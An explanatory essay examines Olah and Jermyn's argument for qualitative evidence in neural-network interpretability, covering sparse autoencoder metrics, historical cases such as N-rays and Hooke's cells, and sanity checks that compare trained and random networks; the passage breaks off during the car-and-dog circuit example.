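# Olah and Jermyn's "Reflections on Qualitative Research" and qualitative evidence in interpretability

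## What the essay claims, and why it turns on the age of the field

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers. Engineers design the training process, but they do not write the methods the network ends up using. Those methods, such as how it tells a dog from a cat, lie somewhere in the millions or billions of numerical weights that training adjusts. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that close study of examples can be strong evidence about these methods, and that in a field this young it is often safer than a single measured number.

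### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron uses its weights to combine numbers from the previous layer into one number, its activation, which it passes on. Early researchers tried to understand networks one neuron at a time, but they kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Many now look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve, and it may correspond to a pattern across many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out one computation.

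The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model that researchers train to rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three features: A represents the activity (1, 0), B represents (0, 1), and C represents (0.6, 0.8). On some sentence, the neurons' activity is (3.1, 3.9). The SAE can rewrite this as 5 × C, which equals (3.0, 4.0). Each value is off by 0.1, so the reconstruction error, here the sum of the squared differences, is 0.02. The SAE can also use 3.1 × A + 3.9 × B, which has no error but needs two active features instead of one. Researchers usually measure sparsity by counting active features, and fewer active features means a sparser result.

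Researchers usually score SAEs by these two numbers, which training trades off against each other. The error matters in large models. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by nearly thirty researchers, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) cite an SAE with 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's own activity, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

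But neither number is evidence of what C means. To find out, someone has to read the sentences on which C is active and see whether they have something in common, such as all being questions. This is qualitative evidence, which comes from inspecting examples, images, weights or cases directly, without first reducing them to a number. Reconstruction error, by contrast, is a summary statistic, one number that stands for a large body of data.

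### The thesis and its concessions

Olah co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes him as one of the first to attempt a systematic program for opening the "black box". Jermyn, a colleague there, has also written with Olah on how networks represent concepts. Their essay, *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. Anthropic's page for the essay gives the date as 8 March 2024.

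Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability researchers should treat qualitative results as "first class citizens" and keep returning to them so as not to get lost or fool themselves. They also want quantitative work wherever it is appropriate, and they think the two kinds help each other, since inspection can show whether a measurement is the right one. They grant that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, and that the line between the two kinds blurs. Scaling laws, for example, which describe the regular way a network's performance improves with its size, come from measurement, yet people are struck by how clean the pattern looks on a graph with logarithmic axes.

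Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability researchers should put inspection first, develop metrics from it, and initially treat those metrics with some suspicion. In a mature science, by contrast, established measurements come first and inspection supplements them.

### The argument from maturity

Olah and Jermyn first support that order with history, arguing that sciences start with what people notice and only later begin to count. Biologists saw cells many decades before cancer researchers counted white blood cells. Their other example is spectral lines, the bright or dark lines at particular colors in the light of a glowing gas or a star. They say these only really became quantitative when Niels Bohr saw them as a clue to the electrons' orbits.

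That is too neat. Spectroscopists had measured wavelengths with great precision for decades before Bohr's model of 1913, and in 1885 Johann Balmer had found a formula for the visible lines of hydrogen. In the form that Johannes Rydberg soon gave it, the formula reads

1/λ = R (1/2² − 1/n²), with n = 3, 4, 5, …

where λ is the wavelength and R a constant that Rydberg could only fit to the data. Setting n to 3 gives hydrogen's red line, at about 656 nanometers. Bohr supplied the reason. As Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, point out, Bohr's formula defines R in terms of the electron's mass and charge, Planck's constant and the speed of light. The numbers were there early, then, and the theory had to account for them. What physicists lacked before 1913 was any idea of what the numbers were about.

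This weakens the claim that a field observes first and measures later, but a better argument remains. In a 1961 paper on measurement, which Bokulich and Bocchi discuss, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that scientists must ultimately judge their instruments by how well the results agree with existing theory. The standard of agreement also differs by field. Kuhn expected the first six or eight digits to match in spectroscopy, while a factor of ten could be good enough in the theory of stellar magnitudes. A field without a theory has neither this check nor a standard of agreement, so its researchers can compute a number to any precision and still not know whether it measures what they hoped.

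The next step concerns hypotheses. Mature fields can rely on single numbers, Olah and Jermyn argue, because they have few live hypotheses left to separate. Their example is a gravitational-wave experiment that tests general relativity against Chern-Simons gravity, a rival that adds a term to Einstein's equations. Both theories predict what the detector should record, so a physicist can pick a quantity x on which they differ, measure it, and compute

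P(x | general relativity) / P(x | Chern-Simons gravity),

the probability of that reading under one theory divided by its probability under the other. A ratio far from 1 favors one of the two. The method works when nearly all the plausible explanations are on the list. If the truth is some third theory that nobody has written down, the ratio will often favor one of the two anyway, and nothing in it will show that both are wrong.

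Researchers in a young field may not yet have thought of the right hypothesis. A physicist of the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed the right one, because nobody yet knew of nuclear reactions. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar case in interpretability, a network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2). A person might do such sums with simple carrying, but the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. If they had just measured whether carrying or a memorized table fitted better, they would have picked a wrong explanation either way.

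A single number also could not have pointed to the right answer. A measurement with ten distinguishable outcomes can sort a thousand hypotheses into ten groups of a hundred on average, but it doesn't help researchers find a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Pictures, lists of examples and tables of weights contain far more detail, which occasionally suggests a new idea.

The Sun example shows that one number cannot supply a missing hypothesis, but it does not show that looking harder at the same object will. Hermann von Helmholtz and Lord Kelvin calculated that slow contraction under gravity could have kept the Sun shining for some tens of millions of years. Geologists needed much longer, and that mismatch between the numbers was one of the best signs that the list of explanations was incomplete. Closer study of the Sun would not have completed the list. The missing idea came from elsewhere,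 after Henri Becquerel found in 1896 that uranium salts fogged a photographic plate. His observation was qualitative, but he was not trying to explain the Sun.

### What Olah and Jermyn take from Kuhn and Lakatos

Olah and Jermyn take their picture of how a science matures largely from Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the model for its further work. A field is pre-paradigmatic when it has not yet agreed on its basic concepts, questions and measurements. In the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn describes electrical research in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some took attraction as basic and explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound. Others thought of electricity as a fluid and so cared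 most about conduction. Olah and Jermyn recommend these pages because they show that researchers decide what to pay attention to before they measure it.

Kuhn was more pessimistic than Olah and Jermyn about what observation achieves without a theory. He calls early fact-gathering nearly random and its usual product "a morass". Early observers of electricity almost never recorded that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the effect seemed mechanical. The Leyden jar, the first device for storing charge, came from people who already believed electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar then did much to win acceptance for his theory. On Kuhn's account, a young science needs people who commit to a guess, a point Olah and Jermyn discuss less.

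Olah and Jermyn take from the philosopher Imre Lakatos the idea that definitions grow out of struggles with examples. Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* follows a class arguing over Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube obeys the formula (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a square picture frame with mitered joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which give 0. Campbell explains in *Grappling with Monsters* that the most common way to defend the formula is to redefine the terms so that the awkward shape no longer counts. In Olah and Jermyn's analogy, awkward examples stand for qualitative findings and definitions for summary statistics.

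### N-rays

Every qualitative discovery that Olah and Jermyn cite from the history of science turned out to be real. This sample is biased, because textbooks seldom discuss striking observations of things that do not exist.

N-rays are the best-known example of the other kind. The French physicist René Blondlot announced them as a new form of radiation in 1903, eight years after the discovery of X-rays. He detected them by eye, as a slight brightening of a small spark or phosphorescent screen. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, hundreds of papers followed, 26 of them by Blondlot. Other physicists saw nothing, and believers replied that the doubters' eyes were not sensitive enough.

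Robert Wood, a skeptical American physicist, visited the laboratory in 1904 and described what he saw in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*. Wood asked the experimenters to tell him, from the brightness of the screen, when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They never got it right, and they announced changes while his hand was still. In the dark, he removed the prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, and the experimenters went on finding the spectrum's bright and dark points in the same places. He also asked them whether he had turned the prism to the left or the right, and they were wrong all three times. Guessing would produce three misses one time in eight, so that result proves little by itself, but someone who could see the spectrum should not have missed at all.

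The episode shows that many trained people can look at the same thing, agree about it, and all be wrong. Kuhn argues in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a later chapter of his book, that what people see depends partly on what experience has taught them to see, and physicists in 1903 had learned to expect new rays.

The N-ray case is weaker evidence against Olah and Jermyn than it first appears. The brightening was at the limit of vision, whereas the observations they have in mind, such as cells under a microscope, are hard to miss. Taking measurements did not prevent the error in Blondlot's laboratory either. The experimenters located the bright and dark points of their spectrum to within a tenth of a millimeter, but this precision was worthless. Wood's remedy was blinding, which means keeping the observer from knowing which condition is in force, and it works for judgments made by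 eye as well as for numbers. For a definitive test, Wood proposed that someone take a dozen or more photographs through two outwardly identical screens, only one of which would block the rays, without knowing which screen was in place.

The story should still worry interpretability researchers, because Wood drew on background knowledge that a young field has little of. Optics was a mature science in 1904, and Wood knew enough of it to be suspicious before he touched the prism. He wrote in his letter that he was surprised a beam 3 millimeters wide could yield a spectrum with details finer than a tenth of a millimeter. Researchers in a young field have less to check their observations against, so immaturity makes those observations untrustworthy, as it does single numbers. It is a reason to distrust metrics, but not by itself a reason to trust what researchers see. Olah and Jermyn therefore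 need a separate way to tell a real pattern from an imagined one.

### Whether interpretability is still young

Olah and Jermyn wrote in 2024 that even the most basic abstraction, the feature, was up for debate. Daniel Tan's *mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) illustrates the problem with an imaginary researcher who encounters what is evidently entropy but lacks the concept. The quantity rises when the system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher decides that it must be "polysemantic", the field's word for a neuron with several unrelated meanings. In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition of a feature, though they added that confused concepts can be useful in practice. Researchers also disagree about what would count as progress. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers should commit either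 to understanding the machine or to improving a metric, because the second goal displaces the first when people pursue both.

The most direct challenge comes from Lee Sharkey, the review's lead author, who argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience. The ideas that networks represent things, and that representations can spread over many neurons and overlap, came from there, as did the methods. Researchers who collect the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron are doing what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959, and those who switch off part of a network are following earlier researchers who cooled or burned parts of brains. Sharkey sees two "waves" of work within this paradigm, one centered on neurons until about 2021 and one centered on SAEs from 2022, and holds that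 the second entered a crisis in 2025. He allows that the answer depends on how the field is classified, and that it could well count as pre-paradigmatic if treated as a branch of machine learning.

If Sharkey is right, Olah and Jermyn overstate how much interpretability researchers have to start from scratch, and there is evidence that acting as if they had to has slowed them down. Neuroscientists had described neurons with mixed responses perhaps as early as 1998. In Sharkey's history, interpretability researchers still built their first wave of work around single neurons, and mixed responses then caused that wave's crisis.

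The maturity argument requires only that researchers do not know which hypotheses to consider or which measurements to trust, so its core survives whatever the field's age in years. A field in crisis can meet that condition as well as a new one. Sharkey's list of unsolved problems begins with the one Olah and Jermyn named in 2024, what a feature is. But the condition may not hold for every question in a field. Nobody has a short list of possible answers to the general question of how a language model represents ideas. Whether one method flags harmful requests more reliably than another has only a few possible answers, so a well-chosen error rate may settle it.

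## How a single number can mislead

### Anscombe's quartet

Olah and Jermyn take their first example of a misleading summary from statistics. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small datasets of eleven points each, to persuade his colleagues to plot their data before analyzing it. The usual summaries come out almost identical for all four. The mean of x is 9 and its variance is 11. The mean of y is 7.50 and its variance is about 4.125. The correlation between x and y is about 0.816, and the best-fitting straight line is

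y = 3.00 + 0.500x

Plots of the four sets look nothing alike. The first is a loose cloud around the line. The second is a smooth arch in which y peaks at 9.26 when x is 11 and falls to 8.10 when x is 14, where the line predicts 10. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a flatter line, about y = 4.0 + 0.35x, and one stray point at (13, 12.74) tilts the fit upward. In the fourth, ten points have the same x, 8, and the whole slope comes from a single point at (19, 12.50).

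*An EDA/Graphics Example*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, attributes the problem to the assumption that the data follow a straight line. A slope is meaningful only if they roughly do, and an analyst has to look at the data to check.

Reporting more numbers is not a safe substitute for looking at the data. Suppose the analyst also reports the largest vertical distance between any point and the line. For the four sets it is 1.92, 1.90, 3.24 and 1.84, which exposes the stray point in the third set but makes the second and fourth look like the first. Other numbers would reveal the problems in those two sets, but the analyst would have to suspect the problems to choose the right numbers. Anscombe built his data to make this point, so the quartet shows that summaries can fail this way, but not how often they do.

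### Measuring the wrong thing carefully

Olah and Jermyn's main complaint concerns proxy metrics, which are easily measured numbers that researchers assume track a property that is hard to measure. In some interpretability papers, they see researchers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to the property they care about, and measure it very rigorously, with line plots and error bars, but never establish that it tracks the property. Error bars cannot establish this, because they only show how much the metric itself varies.

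Olah and Jermyn call this a kind of cargo-cult science. The phrase comes from *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974), a commencement address at Caltech. Feynman described South Sea islanders who had seen wartime planes land with goods and wanted the planes to return. They lit fires along imitation runways and put a man in a wooden hut, with pieces of wood for headphones and bamboo for antennas. The form was perfect, but no planes came. Feynman thought such science lacked thorough honesty about whatever might make a result wrong. Olah and Jermyn, whose only named example is from their own work, make a milder charge, because an honest, careful researcher can still skip the step that matters.

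### The tanh penalty

Jermyn and three colleagues had described that example a month earlier, in the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). To make an SAE sparse, researchers commonly add a penalty proportional to each feature's activation, called an L1 penalty. This has a side effect, shrinkage. Suppose the right value for a feature is 5 and the penalty equals the activation a. Training then minimizes

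(5 − a)² + a

which is smallest at a = 4.5. The SAE therefore understates its active features, and the researchers believed that this was part of the reason its reconstructions were poor.

They replaced the L1 penalty with (A/B) tanh(Bx), where x is the activation, A and B are constants, and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Near zero, this penalty rises as steeply as an L1 penalty of strength A, so it still pushes barely active features to zero. For strong activations it is almost flat, so shrinking them barely reduces the penalty. With A and B both set to 1, the feature in the example has an activation of 4.9999.

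Two numbers improved. One was the average count of active features. The other was "loss recovered", which researchers compute by replacing part of a model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicts text:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

L is the model's prediction error, or loss. L_original is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss when researchers set that activity to zero. A perfect SAE scores 1. The SAEs with the tanh penalty had a better trade-off between the two numbers, often by a wide margin.

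But when the researchers inspected the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced this to features that were active far too often, the most frequent on more than 10% of inputs. They could not have detected this from the average count, because an average of 50 active features can come from 10,000 features that are each active 0.5% of the time or from 250 that are each active 20% of the time. The researchers varied A, B and the SAE's design, but failed to fix the problem and dropped the approach.

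Here, inspection caught a problem that two metrics missed, though a third number, the frequency, then helped explain it. The 2024 inspection showed that one family of SAEs was bad, but it did not settle whether the tanh penalty was at fault, and the researchers said at the time that they had no solid theory of the cause. Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates* presented a training recipe that again used a tanh penalty, this time with features that stay at zero until they pass a learned threshold.

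Loss recovered can also make an SAE look better than it is, as the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in 2024 in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. A reply to his post gives an example. If the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE and 13 with the activity set to zero, the SAE recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91%. The score is high only because the model performs so badly with the activity set to zero. Each further reduction in loss takes far more computing power than the last, so a rise from 2 to 3 can undo most of a model's training. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs reduced a model to the level of one trained with a hundredth to a tenth of the computing power, and the best he knew of was OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE. He preferred to measure SAEs by this equivalent computing power, which is harder to calculate because it requires knowing how loss falls with computing power for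 that kind of model.

### Why researchers like single numbers

Olah and Jermyn give two reasons why summary statistics are popular, the first of them practical. They describe line plots, equations and even terminology as interfaces through which scientists think about data. The common interfaces work in almost every field, but a line plot needs a single number for each point. Researchers who want to show something richer, such as thousands of features with the text that activates each, usually have to build their own interactive display, much as early chemists blew their own glassware.

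The other reason is social. Colleagues see a researcher who presents results in a familiar format as, at worst, "still doing science." Olah and Jermyn warn that in a young field, this attitude lets numbers that nobody has checked go unchallenged.

They offer no evidence for either explanation, and they leave out a simpler one, that inspecting features by hand takes a long time. At one minute per feature, a person would need more than 1,000 hours to inspect an SAE with 65,000 features, and researchers often want to compare dozens of SAEs.

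### Later tests of SAE metrics

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether improving SAEs on the standard metrics also makes them better in other ways. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small language models and scored them on eight metrics. One measures how well a single feature picks out a known concept, such as a profession. Another measures whether researchers can change one fact in the model without disturbing related ones, for instance changing the country Paris is in to Japan while leaving its language as French.

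Gains on the standard metrics did not reliably carry over to other metrics. The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE, which learns features at several levels of generality. It reconstructed activity somewhat worse than the leading designs at the same sparsity, but it did best on five of the eight metrics within the usual range of sparsity.

One cause is that rewarding sparsity encourages a defect called absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a feature for each must activate both on the word "pig". If it learns "pig" and "mammal except pigs" instead, it only has to activate one. The reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity is better, but anyone who relies on the mammal feature will miss pigs. As Karvonen and colleagues made their SAEs larger, reconstruction generally improved while absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Google DeepMind's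 interpretability team also came to regret relying on the standard metrics.

The new metrics had problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's tests, which he had helped to develop. He reran them on the same SAE with different random seeds, applied them to SAEs at successive stages of training, and tried those he could on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Two tests failed badly. One measures whether switching off a few features removes a bias from a classifier, such as a link between gender and profession. On the artificial data, it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin had built from the known features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other measures whether switching off the features for one category leaves related categories intact. In versions that switch off 500 features, both scores fell during training, as if an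 untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Matryoshka SAEs had led on both tests, so two of their five wins are now weaker evidence.

Chanin also found that reconstruction error separated the SAEs more cleanly than any other metric and had the smoothest curves. But Karvonen and colleagues had found it to be an unreliable guide to the other metrics, so it was also one of the metrics that most needed justifying.

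### Numbers about circuits

Similar problems arise when researchers look for circuits. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how often two competent analysts using the same model and software would reach different conclusions. The model was GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and took every setting from a published implementation. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 of which produced a circuit, and turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the computation happens and how many components it involves.

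The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) placed the work in the model's early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. When Mahale compared only analyses that used the same evaluation metric, 59.4% of pairs still differed. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When he dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs differed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry some information, though less than a reader of any single analysis would assume.

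The random seed selected the test sentences, and holding it fixed lowered the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Researchers often compute error bars by repeating an analysis with new seeds, but here those error bars would have shown hardly any of the disagreement.

Mahale studied one small model from 2019 and one task, and his rule for choosing circuit sizes excluded more than half of the combinations. The result also doesn't favor inspection over measurement, because someone who closely studied one of these circuits without seeing the others would be misled as easily as someone who scored it.

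Even a stable number may not support the claim that researchers attach to it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, distinguish showing that an intervention changed something from showing that the proposed mechanism is the reason. They list what four common measurements leave open:

| Method | Number usually reported | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (copying activity from one run of the model into another) | How much the output changes | The effect may travel through a parallel pathway |
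| SAE steering (changing behavior by turning a feature up or down) | How much the behavior changes | The feature may be a mixture of simpler ones, or one of many equally good ways to divide up the activity |
| Causal abstraction (matching parts of a network to the variables of a simpler model) | How well the two match | The search may have found a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation (deleting the part that seems to hold a concept) | How much performance drops | If nothing drops, the concept may be spread more widely |

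*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes such a failure in a toy network whose true circuit the researchers knew. Cross-layer transcoders are related to SAEs and imitate the computation across a network's layers. Here they replaced a chain of several steps with direct one-step links, which gave the right output but a wrong description of the pathway. The usual sparsity penalties encouraged this error.

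Lin and Liu also checked how often researchers treat such numbers as proof of a mechanism without stating the assumptions this requires. They judged that five of ten well-known papers did so fully and three partly. One of the five is *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper on SAEs that Olah and Jermyn co-wrote. In a second sample of 30 papers, the count was 19 or 26, depending on how they resolved disagreements between two readers. The second count is weak evidence because those readers saw only abstracts and basic details, and authors may well state their assumptions later in the paper.

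### Whether metrics can be repaired

Much of this evidence can also be used to defend measurement. Chanin could show that two metrics were bad because they were public and anyone could run them on an SAE of known quality. He also found a more reliable version of the concept test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Its scores varied by about 0.2% between reruns. Outsiders can't rerun a private impression, so when Anthropic's note reported in a single sentence that the tanh features were much harder to interpret, they had to trust the researchers.

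This is a strong argument for making judgments public, but a weaker one for starting with metrics. Researchers can make their impressions public by publishing a random sample of features and letting others rate them blind. They can also turn what they notice into a measurement, as Olah and Jermyn recommend. Karvonen and colleagues did this with absorption. They inspected features by hand, saw cases that the existing metric missed, and revised the metric. The August 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* presents the team's own tests of how interpretable features are.

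Repairing a metric also requires something to check it against. Chanin had such a standard only for artificial data, where the true features were known by design, and two of the six tests could not run on that data because they need real language. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Shortly after the essay appeared, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues acknowledged in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* that Anthropic had no gold standard for judging an SAE, but still called the training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the sparsity penalty, "a useful proxy". The tanh SAEs had looked good on much the same two quantities, but the researchers found problems when they read the features.

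## How to tell a real pattern from an artifact

Reading the features exposed the trouble with the tanh SAEs, but direct observation can also mislead, as it did the physicists who believed they saw evidence of N-rays. Olah and Jermyn judge whether a qualitative result is real mainly by looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern that could only come from the thing under study and not from noise or measurement. Researchers can recognize such a pattern before they understand it.

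This definition requires that the pattern be too complex to have arisen by chance and that only the object of study could have produced it.

### Cells, DeepDream and curve detectors

In 1665 Robert Hooke published drawings of cork under a microscope, showing rows of small walled compartments that he called cells. Olah and Jermyn argue that the compartments are too regular to be noise and too complex to come from the instrument. A lens flare can distort an image, but it cannot produce hundreds of little boxes. An observer can also check by sliding the cork sideways, since the boxes will move with it while a flaw in the lens would stay put. Hooke still mistook the compartments for channels that carried the plant's juices, and biologists did not recognize cells as the basic units of living things until the 1830s.

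DeepDream, which Google engineers published in 2015, measures how strongly one layer of an image network responds to a picture, changes every pixel slightly to increase that response, and repeats this many times. Clouds turn into dogs, eyes and towers. Random variation would not produce recognizable dogs, so chance is easy to rule out. The dogs could still come from the starting picture or from a rule the engineers added to keep neighboring pixels similar. Starting from random static rules out the picture, and the smoothing rule contains no information about dogs, so the detail must come from the network's weights. When the engineers generated images of dumbbells, the dumbbells had arms attached, presumably because the training photographs often showed someone lifting them.

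The third example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 that early interpretability researchers studied closely. Some of its neurons respond to curves of a particular orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the weights that connect these neurons to curve neurons in a later layer. Each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each position in the image patch. The positive weights trace out a curve where the two neurons prefer the same orientation, and the weights are mostly negative where they prefer opposite orientations. The pattern rotates with the orientation. If the signs in a 5-by-5 grid were coin tosses, any particular arrangement would turn up about once in 34 million tries (2²⁵), and here many grids fit the same pattern. The pattern is also unlikely to come from anything other than the network, because researchers read the weights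 directly from it without feeding it an image.

### Chance and cherry-picking

Olah and Jermyn compare the signal of structure to statistical significance. In a significance test, researchers start with a hypothesis, ideally one they registered before seeing the data, and calculate how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as theirs. A researcher who relies on the signal of structure notices a pattern without having a hypothesis that predicted it, and rejects chance as the explanation because chance could not produce anything close to that pattern.

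This method doesn't calculate a probability, because nobody has a model of what cork would look like "by chance". It therefore has no known error rate and works only when the case is so extreme that a rough guess is enough. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability still has many such cases. They say that people in mature fields have generally found the obvious patterns already.

They also make a bolder claim, that a striking enough example counts even if the researcher cherry-picked it. Simple arithmetic illustrates why. Suppose a researcher looks at 10,000 neurons and publishes only the most impressive. A coincidence with a probability of one in a thousand will turn up about ten times:

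10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10

so publishing one proves nothing. For a coincidence with a probability of one in a trillion, the expected number is

10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 1/100,000,000

Even if a thousand other kinds of pattern, each as unlikely, would have impressed the researcher equally, the chance of seeing one by coincidence would still be only 1 in 100,000. This is why it would not matter if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects without mentioning them.

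But the argument rules out only chance. An instrument or method can also produce an intricate pattern every time. When a real structure and a systematic artifact would both make the observation nearly certain, the observation is not evidence for one over the other, however unlikely it would be as a coincidence. Significance tests have the same limitation, because a miscalibrated scale can produce a very small p-value.

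In the 1950s, biologists using electron microscopes saw intricate folded membranes inside bacterial cells. They named these mesosomes, and for some two decades they proposed functions for them. The membranes were too elaborate to be noise, and many laboratories saw them. But the folds came from the chemicals used to preserve the cells, and largely vanished when researchers froze the cells rapidly instead. Complexity was good evidence that what Hooke saw was real, because his equipment had few ways of adding detail. It is weaker evidence when researchers process their samples heavily before looking at them.

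### Looking for other sources

Olah and Jermyn's signs of good qualitative work include the signal of structure and a principled understanding of what one is looking at and why it makes sense to look there. For example, looking through a magnifying glass makes sense because it makes things bigger, and looking at a network's weights makes sense because the network computes with them. Looking through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is harder to justify, because it is a second trained model that can fail in its own ways.

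Olah and Jermyn become suspicious of structure when several things interact, such as a network and the image it is processing, because any of them could have supplied it. Their example is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision. Such maps can look like neat sketches of the object, but for certain methods most of that structure comes from the original photograph. Olah and Jermyn conclude that these maps need support from some other argument or experiment, not that they are worthless.

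In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew its saliency maps again. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change drastically. Some methods passed this test, but others, including guided backpropagation, still outlined the object much as a simple edge detector would.

### Random networks and random autoencoders

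Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. To score each feature, they had a language model describe it from examples of text on which it was active. The same language model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts were ones on which the feature was active.

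The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that an SAE can learn a feature for "tasks" from a random network because the network, though it scrambles its input, scrambles that word in a similar way each time. The feature's examples look clean and their regularity is real, but it comes from the text rather than from anything the network has learned.

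Heap and colleagues could still tell the networks apart by measuring how many different words activate a feature. They used entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on word i. (With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to one word scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight words scores 3.) In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks it tended to stay low. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions well. One in the largest model responded to phrases about economic development.

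This is a problem for anyone who trusts an average interpretability score or inspects only a few tidy features. But it supports Olah and Jermyn's advice to move from inspection to measurement. Heap and colleagues expected the random networks to have simpler features, and found a metric that measured the difference. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained networks.

A follow-up randomized the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on two language models, holding some parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. In the version that did best, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random one. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. It also did about as well as normal SAEs at picking out a known concept with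 a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and at changing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

These numbers make the SAEs look more random than they were. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction of length 1 could still have a component of 0.6 at right angles to its starting direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Training could therefore still change each feature considerably. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, one SAE design explained 58% of the variation in the model's activity, compared with 85% for the normal version and 79% for the loosely constrained one. When they froze the part that decides when each feature is active, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

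In the single-feature test, by contrast, even completely frozen directions could match normal training, at about 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will fit any given concept by chance. This is the cherry-picking problem again, but here the odds of a coincidence are nearer one in a thousand than one in a trillion. They also read the best-scoring features from a sample of 200 and found convincing ones in the constrained SAEs, such as a feature for words about kindness and other good traits. A description that fits a list of sentences is much weaker evidence than the boxes Hooke saw.

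The two studies test different claims. Heap and colleagues ask whether a pattern depends on what the network learned. Korznikov and colleagues keep the trained network, so their SAEs may well reflect something real in it. Their results challenge the further claim that an SAE has found the units into which the network itself divides its activity.

### The car-and-dog circuit

Researchers can still misinterpret a pattern that passes both tests. In 2019 Olah and Nick Cammarata found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detected cars. It connected strongly to neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They published this circuit in *Zoom In* as an example of superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but they rarely interfere if only a few features are active at once.

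Suppose a car activates each of four dog neurons at strength 0.5, while a dog activates just one of them at strength 1. A later neuron that adds up the four activations and halves the total gets 1 for the car and 0.5 for the dog. With a threshold of 0.75, it detects cars, so the network can recover the car even though it is "hidden" among dog neurons.

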